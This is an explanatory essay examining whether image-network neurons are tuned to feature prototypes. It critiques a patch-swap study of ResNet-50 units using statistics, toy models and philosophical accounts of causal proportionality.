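# Is a neuron tuned to a feature prototype, or to anything that activates it strongly? What patch-swap tests can show

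## What does it mean to say that a neuron is tuned to a prototype?

An image-recognition network consists of thousands of small computing elements called neurons, and much of interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, is about finding what a given neuron responds to. The usual method is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the image patches that activate the neuron most. These patches often fall into groups, each showing a different kind of thing. Researchers call each group, or its average, a prototype, and describe the neuron as tuned to it. Neuroscientists talk about cells in the visual cortex in much the same way. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) swapped patches between images and concluded that the neurons it studied respond to particular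 prototypes, and not just to anything that activates them strongly. How strong a claim this is depends on what "tuned" and "prototype" mean, and both words are used in several senses.

### What a unit computes

A convolutional network processes an image in layers, each made up of channels. At each position of the previous layer, a channel multiplies the incoming numbers by the same small set of weights and adds up the results. A step called ReLU then sets negative totals to zero. This produces a grid of numbers called the channel's activation map. A "unit" or "neuron" here means one whole channel, and its activation is the number at one position in that grid.

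Gupta and Kumar studied ResNet-50, a standard network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Most of their results concern its last stage, layer4, which has 2,048 channels. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, each channel produces a 7-by-7 map of 49 activations.

Each activation depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width of that region as

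$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the weight grid in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions layer $i$ moves at each step. Two layers with grids three wide, the lower one moving two pixels at a time, give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pixels. In deep networks this adds up fast. At the end of layer4 the formula gives more than 400 pixels, which is wider than the whole image. But the pixels do not all count equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence has a bell shape, and that the part that matters in practice fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. So "the patch a unit responds to" has softer edges than a neat square crop suggests.

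### From patches to prototypes

To collect a unit's top-activating patches, Gupta and Kumar ran the Tiny-ImageNet photographs (small pictures in 200 classes, enlarged to 224 pixels) through the network and ranked every activation in the unit's maps. They kept the 50 highest and cropped the image around the place each one came from. Even the 10,000 validation images of Tiny-ImageNet supply 490,000 positions, and 50 is only about 0.01% of those. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the method may miss whatever the unit responds to at moderate strength.

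For example, the top patches for one of their units, channel 1680 of layer4, are about 54% upright, column-like structures (roughly 27 patches) and 46% foliage (roughly 23).

The split comes from a second network, the encoder. Gupta and Kumar used CLIP, which turns each patch into a vector of 512 numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on images with their captions, so pictures of similar things tend to get similar vectors. Rescaling the vectors to length one places every patch on a sphere, where two patches are close when the angle between them is small. K-means, a standard algorithm, then sorts the points into clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

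K-means requires the number of clusters to be set in advance. Gupta and Kumar tried two to five and kept the number with the highest average silhouette coefficient, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a point's mean distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ is its mean distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A patch with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$ scores 0.6, and a patch halfway between two clusters scores about zero. They never tried one cluster, so the method always splits the patches into at least two. Channel 1721, their contrast case, fires consistently on dog faces, but even its patches form small subclusters by pose and viewpoint.

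Strictly, a prototype is the average of the 512-number CLIP codes in one cluster. Gupta and Kumar compare that average with the codes of 1,602 text prompts to name the cluster. They also use the word loosely, for the cluster itself and for the kind of thing its patches show. This is mostly harmless, but a prototype in the strict sense is a point in CLIP's space, not an image. ResNet-50 doesn't use that space, and nobody has measured channel 1680's response to the prototype.

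In visual neuroscience, "prototype" means something quite different. Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior*, recorded from 128 sites in the visual cortex of two macaques. For each experiment they picked one site, showed the monkey 30 images from an image-generating network, and passed the firing rates to a search algorithm, which proposed new inputs to the generator that were likely to raise the rate. They repeated this process and called the final images prototypes, after the psychological theory that an abstract template can summarise a complicated concept. Each prototype is a picture shaped by the neuron's own firing. In inferotemporal cortex, the late visual area that deals with objects, the final pictures drew stronger responses than reference images chosen to excite the site in 61 percent of experiments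 in one monkey and 55 percent in the other. CLIP averages have not been shown to do this. Their advantage is that a unit can have several of them, while a search for higher firing ends at one kind of image and may miss another that the unit also responds to strongly.

### Why a unit might have two

Channel 1680 looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated. In the best-known example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper distinguishes this unit from one that responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, which are two cases of the same thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "seemingly unrelated inputs". The word "seemingly" is apt because people may fail to notice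 what two groups of patches share.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. Olah and colleagues traced a car detector in InceptionV1 and found that the next layer spreads its signal over units that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so later layers can still tell them apart. But a neuron can also come to respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues analyse a toy network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each calling for a different prediction. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that responds to both. In their survey of the field, *Understanding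 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list superposition as a hypothesis.

### Four things "tuned" can mean

The weakest reading of "channel 1680 is tuned to columns" is that columns drive it, meaning that putting a column in the receptive field raises the activation. This is a causal claim, so it rules out the possibility that columns merely occur alongside the feature that actually raises the activation. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate this problem with apples. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness, so the experiment needs apples that are ripe but green. Still, saying that columns drive the channel excludes very little, because foliage drives it too, and many other things may drive it slightly.

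A stronger reading is that the unit is selective, meaning that columns activate it more than other things do. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) measures selectivity by dividing a neuron's response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all features. If channel 1680 gave 10 to columns, 9 to foliage and 1 to dog faces (invented figures), it would score 0.5, whereas the paper generally reserves "monosemantic" for scores above 0.999. The measure requires a full list of features, which the experimenter has for a toy model but nobody has for photographs. The result also depends on what columns are compared with, since in this example the channel responds much more to columns than to dog faces but only slightly more than to foliage.

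How well a unit seems tuned to a feature also depends on how one defines the feature. Pohl and colleagues distinguish two quantities, both based on the mutual information $I(s;r)$ between a feature $s$ and a response $r$. Sensitivity, $I(s;r)/H(s)$, is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity, $I(s;r)/H(r)$, is the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for. Suppose a quarter of all images show columns, another quarter show foliage and the rest show neither, and the unit is on for columns and foliage and off otherwise. Its sensitivity to columns is then 0.38 and its specificity 0.31, both poor. Redefining the feature as "columns or foliage" raises both to 1, although the unit hasn't changed.

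"Tuned" can also mean that the response falls as the image departs from a column. Thinning the shaft, bending it or blurring its edges should each lower the activation. This is the tuning curve of classical neuroscience, and I think it is what people tend to imagine when they read the word "prototype", a best example surrounded by poorer ones.

A unit can respond more strongly to columns than to anything else on the list without being tuned to a column prototype. Its activation might keep rising as the columns get taller and starker than any in the cluster, in which case it doesn't peak at the prototype.

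Finally, "tuned to columns" can describe what the unit contributes to the rest of the network. Layer4 is the last stage before ResNet-50 computes its class scores, so one could change channel 1680's activation without changing the image and see which scores change, perhaps those for buildings, something leafy, or both. Pohl and colleagues call this dimension functionality and regard interventions on the response itself as the strongest evidence for it. Their classic example is an experiment in which electrically stimulating motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys shifted the direction of motion that the animals reported. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and interventions on those activations affect the model's behaviour for both. By that definition, 50 patches of columns and leaves are not enough to show that channel 1680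 is polysemantic.

Olah and colleagues gathered all four kinds of evidence for one family of units, the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Images optimised to excite these units were full of curves. Straight lines and sharp corners did not excite the units strongly. As a curve was rotated, one unit's response gradually faded while the response of the unit for the next orientation grew. Later units that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and similar shapes. Olah and colleagues did not rule out that some rare other stimulus might also excite the curve detectors.

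Gupta and Kumar mix these readings. They call their clusters "causally effective" features, which means that the features drive the neuron. They also write that the neuron responds "specifically" to a particular prototype, which is a claim about selectivity. Finally, they conclude that the neuron "is tuned to detect" these features, which suggests that detecting them is its function in the network. A patch swap changes the image and measures only the neuron's own activation, so it provides no evidence about that function.

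### The same trouble with "monosemantic"

The term "monosemantic", the opposite of "polysemantic", is similarly ambiguous. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, finds five criteria in use, and a unit can meet one without meeting another. A unit may count as monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, because it reliably detects a particular concept, because a short description fits its behaviour, because it plays a single causal role, or because nobody can split it into smaller components.

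Recent methods for scoring units differ widely in what they measure. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) scores a unit by how much the inputs that activate it have in common. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) has a language model judge whether a theme of one to five words covers a list of concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measures how much better an explanation predicts a unit's activations on new inputs than an uninformative guess does, but notes that predicting well is not sufficient proof of monosemanticity.

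Channel 1680 would probably do badly on coherence, since columns and leaves share little. A language model might find no theme, or it might settle on "formal gardens" and give a high score. The description "columns or foliage" could predict the activations very well, even though it names two things. And if the channel turned out to affect the class scores as one cue, perhaps for parks, it would still have a single causal role. The criteria do tend to agree, but with plenty of room for exceptions. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a strong rank correlation of 0.71 between monosemanticity and a structural property, stability, across 40 combinations of dataset, model and method.

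*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* proposes sorting the criteria by role. Some supply inconclusive evidence, and others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Only two define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and breaking it down further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. If that is right, two clusters in CLIP's space are at most a reason to suspect that channel 1680 carries two variables. Settling the question would require examining how the rest of ResNet-50 uses the channel's activation.

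## How was the patch-swap test done, and what did it find?

The patch swap belongs to an older family of experiments in which researchers change one region of an image and record how a unit's activation changes. Early versions covered the region. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the total activation of one channel in the last convolutional layer. They chose the channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. With a photograph of a Pomeranian, both the channel's activation and the network's confidence in "Pomeranian" fell when the square covered the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not a nearby ball, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". With a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the car, but the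 classification depended most on a wheel.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used occlusion to measure how much of an image a unit depends on. They took the images that activated a unit most and made about 5,000 copies of each, with a random patch 11 pixels wide in a different place in each copy. They then mapped how much the activation changed when each part of the image was covered, with large changes marking the pixels that mattered. Averaging these maps over many images gave an empirical receptive field. In the last pooling layer of a network trained on scenes, this field was about 72 pixels wide on average, compared with a theoretical receptive field of 195 pixels.

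A later experiment tested whether people could predict how occlusion would change a unit's activation after studying images that excite the unit. They should be able to if those images explain the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran this test on units of InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and found where covering it with a 90-by-90-pixel square would reduce the activation most and where it would leave the activation highest. Participants saw both covered versions, along with nine reference images for the unit, and picked the version they thought activated it more.

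Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants whose reference images were synthetic pictures, optimised to excite the unit, chose correctly 67 percent of the time. Those shown strongly activating photographs did about as well. But participants with no reference images scored 60 percent, perhaps because they could often choose correctly by picking the version that hides less of the main object, a rule that scored 63 percent on its own. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants.

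Seeing nine photographs that strongly activate a unit improved people's predictions by about seven points, on pairs of occlusions that the researchers had chosen to differ as much as possible in their effect. Accuracy varied a lot between units, and for a few it was high. Still, the result is a reason to test what a unit detects with interventions, rather than trust an impression just because the unit's top patches look alike.

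Covering a patch is a limited test because it only takes something away. If a grey square over a column lowers a unit's activation, something about the column was driving the unit, but a clump of leaves in the same spot might have driven it just as well. Gupta and Kumar tested this by pasting in other patches.

### Choosing the units

The patch-swap test needs groups of patches to swap between, so most of the work comes before any swap. The Tiny-ImageNet photographs run through ResNet-50 are only 64 pixels wide, according to the *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*, so enlarging them to 224 pixels stretches each one 3.5 times. Neighbouring positions in a layer4 map are 32 pixels apart in the enlarged picture, or about nine pixels in the original, so a unit has little fine detail to respond to.

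Gupta and Kumar clustered the top 50 patches of each channel in layer3 and layer4, as they did for channel 1680. For most of the high-scoring layer4 units, the best number of clusters was two or three.

They then ranked the channels by their own score, the Polysemanticity Index (PSI), which is meant to be high when a unit's top patches fall into clearly different groups. PSI is the product of three scores.

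The separability score, $S$, is the average silhouette coefficient of the best clustering, so it is high when the clusters are compact and far apart.

The class-alignment score, $Q$, measures how well the clusters match the dataset's own labels. Each patch inherits the class of the photograph it came from, and $Q$ is the normalised mutual information between class $y$ and cluster $l$:

$$Q = \frac{2\,I(y;l)}{H(y)+H(l)}$$

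$Q$ is 1 if each cluster corresponds to exactly one class and 0 if cluster and class are unrelated. Suppose a unit has two clusters of 25 patches, each with five patches from each of five classes, and no class appears in both clusters. The class then determines the cluster, so $I(y;l)$ is 1 bit. $H(l)$ is also 1 bit, but $H(y)$ is 3.32 bits because there are ten classes, so $Q$ is only 0.46. $Q$ is therefore lower when a cluster contains several classes, even if they all show the same kind of thing.

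The distinctness score, $D$, measures how clearly CLIP can name a unit's clusters. Gupta and Kumar put each of the 200 class names and 67 general concepts into six phrasings, giving the 1,602 prompts mentioned earlier. For each cluster, they found the two prompts closest to its average CLIP code and subtracted the lower similarity from the higher. In a made-up example, if the best prompt scores 0.31 and the runner-up 0.28, the gap is 0.03. $D$ is the average gap over the unit's clusters. A large value means that, on average, one prompt fits a cluster clearly better than any other, but the formula doesn't compare the names of different clusters.

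These raw scores have different scales, and random data would not score exactly zero on them. Gupta and Kumar therefore compared each score with 20 randomised versions. For $Q$ they shuffled the cluster labels among the patches. For $D$ they used prompts from an unrelated domain or shuffled the prompts. For $S$ they rotated the CLIP codes at random, which is a strange baseline because a rotation leaves all the distances between patches unchanged. Each score then goes through the same conversion, shown here for $S$:

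$$\hat S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{S-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the randomised scores (the original formula also adds a tiny constant to $\sigma_S$ to avoid dividing by zero). A score at chance level becomes 0.5. The index is

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat S \cdot \hat Q \cdot \hat D$$

so a unit at chance on all three gets 0.125, and a unit two standard deviations above chance on all three gets about 0.68. Because the scores multiply, a unit that does superbly on two of them but is at chance on the other can't get above 0.5.

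If you pick one real unit and one randomised unit at random, the real one has the higher PSI 98.7 percent of the time in layer4 and 94 percent of the time in layer3. The median layer4 unit also scored higher than three quarters of the layer3 units. The best-scoring layer3 units tended to respond to textures and simple patterns, such as fur or latticework, and the best-scoring layer4 units to objects and their parts, such as dog faces and car wheels.

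The ranking is not very stable, though. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches per unit instead of 50, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.42. They ran the swaps only on units with high scores, so a slightly different setting would probably have changed which units they tested.

Similar scores are still in use. *DUNE* (2026), a paper on separating the features mixed together in polysemantic neurons, takes the 30 examples that most activate a unit, splits their CLIP embeddings into two K-means clusters and measures the distance between the cluster averages. Gupta and Kumar have since proposed another index in *DPMI*, based on a statistical model that infers the number of clusters from the data instead of searching a fixed range. But clustering patches, however well, can't show that the contents of a cluster cause the unit to respond, which is what the swaps were meant to test.

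### The five kinds of swap

Gupta and Kumar selected ten high-PSI units from the 2,048 in layer4. For each unit they took an image, replaced the patch where the unit's activation peaked, and ran the edited image through the network. The outcome is the change in the unit's activation at that position:

$$\Delta A_c = A_c(\text{edited image}) - A_c(\text{original image})$$

The host is the image that receives the patch, and the donor is the source of the new patch. There were five conditions.

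| Condition | What went into the host | Where | Reported change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | A patch from the same cluster as the one it replaced | At the peak | Mean rise of 0.15 |
| Non-aligned | A patch from another cluster of the same unit | At the peak | Fall |
| Random | A patch from an unrelated unit | At the peak | Fall |
| Shuffled position | An aligned patch | At a random other location | About zero |
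| Ablate elsewhere | An unspecified modification | In a different region | No similar rise |

Channel 1680 can serve as an example, though Gupta and Kumar don't identify the ten units and it may not be one of them. The host is a photograph in which the channel responds most strongly to a column. In the aligned condition, a column from a different photograph replaces the original column. In the non-aligned condition, one of the foliage patches replaces it. The random donor might be a dog's face, if dog faces excite the unrelated unit. In the shuffled-position control, the new column goes elsewhere in the picture, and in the last control, some other part of the picture changes.

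The comparison between aligned and non-aligned donors is the one that bears on prototypes. Both donors come from the same unit's list of 50, so both activated it strongly in their original photographs, but they belong to different clusters. The random donor was not chosen for being on the list, so it gives an idea of what happens when a patch with no known connection to the unit replaces the peak patch. The other two controls check whether the activation rises whenever the image is altered, or whenever the right sort of patch appears anywhere in it.

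Aligned donors raised the activation by 0.15 on average. Gupta and Kumar describe this figure as relative to the neuron's "typical activation range", but they don't define the range. If they mean a fraction of it, a unit whose activation normally runs from 0 to 4 went up by 0.6. Non-aligned and random donors lowered the activation. Gupta and Kumar call these decreases significant but don't give their sizes in the text, so readers can't tell from it whether foliage did nearly as well as a column or no better than a dog's face.

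Gupta and Kumar compared the aligned condition with the controls using paired t-tests and report p < 0.05. A paired t-test takes the difference between two conditions within each pair, such as the aligned result minus the non-aligned result for the same unit, and checks whether the average difference is large compared with its scatter. The paper doesn't describe a separate test of whether the falls themselves, rather than the gap between aligned donors and controls, differ from zero.

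They infer from the drops in activation that a feature does not drive the neuron just because it activates the neuron strongly elsewhere. In their view, the neuron responds "specifically to features from a particular prototype". Whether the data support this depends partly on how a unit that responds to any high-activating feature would have behaved in the same experiment.

They also conclude from the shuffled-position control that the unit is sensitive to where the feature appears within its receptive field. They measured the activation at the original site, where the original patch was presumably still in place, and it hardly changed. A convolutional channel applies the same weights at every position, so a column pasted into the far corner could have produced a strong activation there without changing this measurement. The result does show that an extra column elsewhere in the image had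 little effect on the response at the original site.

### Details missing from the published account

Gupta and Kumar leave out several details that a reader would need to repeat the swaps. They define the patch size as the receptive field size of a unit in that layer but give no number. The theoretical receptive field is 483 pixels wide, according to the *receptive field* software library, but a patch that large would leave no other location for the shuffled-position control, so they must have used a smaller one. A 64-pixel patch would replace about 8 percent of the image and a 160-pixel patch about half of it, which would be quite different experiments. They also don't say whether they blended the edges of the new patch into its surroundings.

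It is also unclear how they selected the hosts. They write in one place of replacing a unit's peak patch "in an image", which could be any image, and in another of replacing the units' highest-activating patches. The second seems more likely, since a host patch has to belong to a cluster before a donor can be aligned with it, and only the top 50 patches have clusters. It also matters which of the 50 they used. If the host was the unit's strongest patch, every donor had produced a lower activation in its own photograph, whereas nearly every donor had produced a higher one if the host came from the bottom of the list.

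Those original values, the native activations, are also missing. Gupta and Kumar must have had them, because they ranked the patches by activation to find the top 50. Publishing them would show whether each unit's two clusters were equally strong, and whether the donors in the aligned condition were as strong as those in the non-aligned condition.

Finally, the results are averages over ten units, with no figures for individual units. Gupta and Kumar write that aligned patches "consistently" increased the activation, which suggests that most units behaved alike, but a few units with large rises and others with none could also produce a mean of 0.15. The number of swaps per unit is also missing, which affects how to interpret the p-values. If each unit contributed one averaged pair, the tests had ten pairs, and a two-sided test would need an average difference of at least 0.72 standard deviations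 to reach p < 0.05. If the tests treated a thousand individual swaps as separate pairs, 0.06 standard deviations would be enough.

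## What is the rival claim that the neuron responds to "any high-activating feature"?

Gupta and Kumar conclude from the patch swaps that a neuron is "not just sensitive to any high-activating feature" but responds to a particular prototype. The swaps can count against the rival claim only if that claim could have been true and would then have led to different results. This is hard to check because a feature is high-activating only relative to a particular neuron, and Gupta and Kumar don't specify which neuron they mean.

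### Two readings

"Any high-activating feature" may mean a feature that strongly activates some neuron or other in the network. The rejected claim would then be that channel 1680, say, responds to anything striking enough to excite units in general, such as sharp contrast. The random condition tests this by taking the donor patch from an unrelated neuron. If a dog's face that excites a different channel activated channel 1680 as well as a column does, channel 1680 would hardly be selective for any particular feature.

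The control is sensible, but few people would have expected random donors to do well, because a channel that responded to everything striking would be unlikely to have only columns and foliage in its top 50. The control also doesn't help decide between columns and foliage.

Alternatively, they may mean a feature that strongly activates the neuron under study, as foliage does for channel 1680. But then every neuron is sensitive to its high-activating features by definition, so no experiment could refute the claim.

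But a patch gets into the top 50 because it strongly activated the neuron in one particular photograph. Foliage that produced an activation of 8 in a picture of a park might produce 8, 5 or nothing in a picture of a courthouse. So one version of the rival claim, which could be false, is that a patch's effect in a new photograph depends on how strongly it activated the neuron in the old one, not on which cluster it belongs to.

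### A version that can fail

Put as a question, once you know a donor's native activation, does knowing its cluster help you predict the response after the swap? Take one host photograph, $h$. Let $N$ be the donor's native activation, $K$ its cluster, and $R$ the activation at the target site after the swap. The rival claim is

$$R \perp\!\!\!\perp K \mid N,\ H=h$$

The double-stemmed symbol means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". So given the donor's native activation and the host, the response is independent of the cluster. In terms of probabilities,

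$$P(R=r \mid N=n,\ K=k,\ H=h) = P(R=r \mid N=n,\ H=h)$$

for every response $r$, native activation $n$ and cluster $k$ that occur together. Among donors with a native activation of 7, for example, columns and foliage should produce the same range of responses. If the columns averaged 7 and the foliage averaged 5 in the same host, the equation would be false.

Without the condition on $N$, columns might do better than foliage in a swap only because the columns were stronger patches to begin with. Similarly, taller schoolchildren read better than shorter ones because they are older, but among children of the same age, height is a poor guide to reading.

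To run the test, an experimenter would paste many donors from both clusters into the same host and plot $R$ against $N$. The quantity of interest is the vertical gap between the two clusters' curves,

$$\delta(n,h) = E[R \mid n,\ \text{column},\ h] - E[R \mid n,\ \text{foliage},\ h]$$

where $E$ stands for the average. If the rival claim is right, the gap is zero everywhere. The two clusters must overlap in native activation for this to work. If every column has a higher native activation than every foliage patch, there are no equally strong patches to compare.

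### Four toy units

Four invented units, with activations from 0 to 10, show how this test differs from comparing aligned and non-aligned swaps. Cluster A contains columns and cluster B contains foliage.

The *either-or unit* responds to columns or foliage, whichever is stronger. It outputs 8 for a column of strength 8 with no foliage, and also for foliage of strength 8 with no column.

The *shared-feature unit* responds to a third feature, C, that is present in both clusters. Suppose C is thin vertical stripes, which appear in both the grooves of the columns and the stems of the foliage. The unit responds to the stripes with an activation of 8 in either kind of patch.

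The *context unit* adds 6 for either kind of patch and 2 more when the surroundings match (a building around a column, or greenery around foliage). Patches from both clusters therefore produce 8 in their original photographs.

The *preference unit* gives 8 to any column and 5 to any foliage, whatever surrounds them.

The table shows the change in activation after each swap, assuming that the rest of the host contains no other columns, foliage or stripes and that patches in the same cluster are equally strong.

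| Unit | Aligned swap | Foliage into a column host | Column into a foliage host | Does the cluster help, given native activation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Shared-feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Context | 0 | −2 | −2 | Yes |
| Preference | 0 | −3 | +3 | No |

The preference unit gets a "no" even though it favours columns, because knowing that a patch is foliage doesn't improve the prediction. Foliage that produced 5 in its own photograph also produces 5 in the courthouse. The same holds when a column and a foliage patch are equally strong. If columns vary from 6 to 10 and foliage from 3 to 7, a column and a foliage patch that both produced 7 in their own photographs will both produce 7 in the new host.

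One formula covers all four units:

$$\Delta A = N_{\text{donor}} - N_{\text{host}} - m$$

Here $N_{\text{host}}$ is the native activation of the patch that the donor replaces, and $m$ is 2 for a non-aligned swap in the context unit and 0 otherwise. Aligned swaps do not change the activation only because the donor and host patches are equally strong. If a column of strength 9 replaced one of strength 7, the activation of every unit that started at 7 would rise by 2.

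Only the context unit contradicts the rival claim, and it makes an odd prototype detector, because it adds the same 6 for a column as for foliage. The choice of examples isn't to blame for this. Write a unit's response as $f(p,s)$, where $p$ is the patch and $s$ is everything around it. The native activation is $f(p,s_{\text{donor}})$ and the response after the swap is $f(p,s_{\text{host}})$. If the surroundings make no difference, these two numbers are equal for every patch, and no further fact about the patch can improve the prediction. So if the cluster does improve it, the surroundings must affect the response, in the old photograph or the new one. (The seam around a pasted patch counts as part of this, since it depends on both $p$ and $s$.)

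The either-or unit is the textbook picture of a polysemantic neuron with two prototypes, and it fits the rival claim perfectly. Evidence against the rival claim would therefore also count against this simple picture, which is awkward for the argument from patch swaps.

The context unit also shows why the formula refers to a particular host. Suppose an experimenter pasted column patches into column hosts and foliage hosts equally often and averaged the responses. The column patches would produce 8 in one kind of host and 6 in the other, for an average of 7. Foliage patches tested the same way would also average 7. The donor's cluster would seem not to matter, even though the response changes by 2 depending on whether it matches the host's.

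The table's predictions also assume that the host has no other columns, foliage or stripes. If a column and some foliage, both of strength 8, sit side by side in the either-or unit's receptive field, replacing the column with a dog's face leaves the activation at 8. The column then appears to do nothing, although it would have been enough on its own to produce that activation. This is overdetermination, a standard problem in the philosophy of causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that it makes researchers who rely on such interventions systematically miss real causes.

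### The pigeon that pecks at red

The either-or unit and the shared-feature unit have identical rows in the table, but most people would want to describe them differently. Philosophers have argued about a similar case for decades.

A pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did it peck because the target was scarlet, or because it was red? Stephen Yablo, who introduced the example in 1992, preferred "red", because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target as well. His term for what "red" has and "scarlet" lacks is proportionality. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, quotes the exact definition, which has two conditions. A property $C$ is proportional to an effect $E$ if

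- $E$ would not have happened had any more general version of $C$ been present without $C$, and
- $E$ would still have happened had $C$ been present without any given more specific version of it.

"Red" passes because the pigeon ignores coloured targets that aren't red and pecks at red targets that aren't scarlet. "Scarlet" fails the first condition because the pigeon also pecks at crimson targets, which are red but not scarlet.

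For the shared-feature unit, "column" is too specific, much as "scarlet" is for the pigeon. The proportional description is "stripes". Replacing a column with foliage is like showing the pigeon a crimson target, because it removes the column but keeps the stripes. The non-aligned condition allows this test, which random donors can't provide. Woodward discusses a comparison, due to the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall, in which the target can only be scarlet or cyan. The pigeon pecks only at scarlet, so pecking correlates perfectly with scarlet, but the comparison doesn't show whether the pigeon would also peck at crimson. Comparing columns only with dog faces has the same weakness.

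### When a description becomes too general

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that the preference for general causes leads to "virtually vacuous" explanations. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone offers it food, tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its cerebellum. "The target was red, or one of these other things happened" then covers more of the conditions for pecking than "the target was red". By this standard it should be the better explanation, but it plainly isn't.

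"Any feature that strongly activates this neuron" is the same kind of description. It includes everything that could produce the response, so it is always true and explains almost nothing.

Woodward replies that red targets and tickling belong in separate variables. An experimenter can change either one without the other, and a blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling. A single variable that combines the two omits this information, so it describes less fully what pecking depends on. The same reasoning suggests a way to tell the toy units apart. If someone could cut the connections that carry the column signal to the either-or unit, it would still respond to foliage. The shared-feature unit doesn't allow this, because the column signal has no separate route to cut.

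Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues instead that the purpose of an explanation is to identify changes that would have prevented the outcome. "The target was red" implies that changing its colour would have been enough to prevent the peck. The long list implies only that the pigeon would not have pecked if every item on it had been absent. This seems right for a single peck, or for asking which patch of a single photograph excited the neuron. But Blanchard limits the argument to single events, and accepts a list of all the causes as a good answer to why pigeons peck in general. What a neuron is tuned to is also a general question, so by this reasoning "columns or foliage" is a good answer. Woodward's reply is more useful here because it gives a reason to distinguish columns from foliage even in a general description.

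The survey article *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* adds a pigeon that resembles the either-or unit even more closely, since it has learned to peck at red objects and at yellow ones. Intuitively, "red or yellow" is two causes, not one. Now suppose that all red or yellow objects turned out to reflect a particular kind of photon, but the pigeon's eye detects only the photons' frequencies. "Red or yellow" would still not be a single cause of the pecking. For the same reason, finding stripes in both the columns and the foliage would not show that a neuron responds to stripes. It might be an either-or unit, and the two things that activate it most strongly might both happen to have stripes.

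*Proportionality* (2021) summarises an older objection from Shapiro and Sober. Suppose one quantity, $X$, determines another, $Y$, and both $X=3$ and $X=22$ give $Y=6$. It would be absurd to deny that $X=3$ caused $Y=6$ just because $X=22$ would have done the same. In reply, the essay treats proportionality as a matter of degree and distinguishes false causal claims from ones that omit something. The claim that the either-or unit responds to columns is true but omits the foliage. It would be false to say that the unit responds only to columns.

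### Screening off

Woodward also has a counterpart to the conditional-independence test, called conditional irrelevance. Some details of a system matter on their own, but changing them makes no further difference once a second set of variables is fixed. The standard example is a gas, whose behaviour depends on the positions and speeds of its molecules. Once the temperature and similar quantities are fixed, the remaining differences between molecules have almost no effect on the gas's large-scale behaviour. Philosophers say that the temperature "screens off" the molecules.

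In the preference unit, native activation screens off the cluster in this sense. Changing the donor from foliage to a column raises the response by 3, but the cluster makes no difference among donors with the same native activation.

The parallel with the gas isn't exact, because temperature is a property of the gas itself, while native activation is measured in another photograph. Native activation can predict the response after a swap, but it doesn't cause it. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* illustrates the difference with a coin hitting the floor. The coin's value predicts the sound very well, because coins of different values have different sizes and shapes, but the size and shape produce the sound. Cluster membership could also predict the response without causing it. If it still helped to predict the response among equally strong donors, something correlated with it would be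 affecting the neuron, and an experimenter would still have to find out what.

### What "specifically" can mean

The "specifically" in Gupta and Kumar's conclusion also has two technical meanings in this literature. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, connects the specificity of a cause partly with the philosopher David Lewis's notion of "influence" and partly with the ideal that each cause has one effect and each effect one cause. Calcott (2017) describes specificity as the degree to which a cause has fine-grained control over its effects, so a volume knob is more specific than a power switch.

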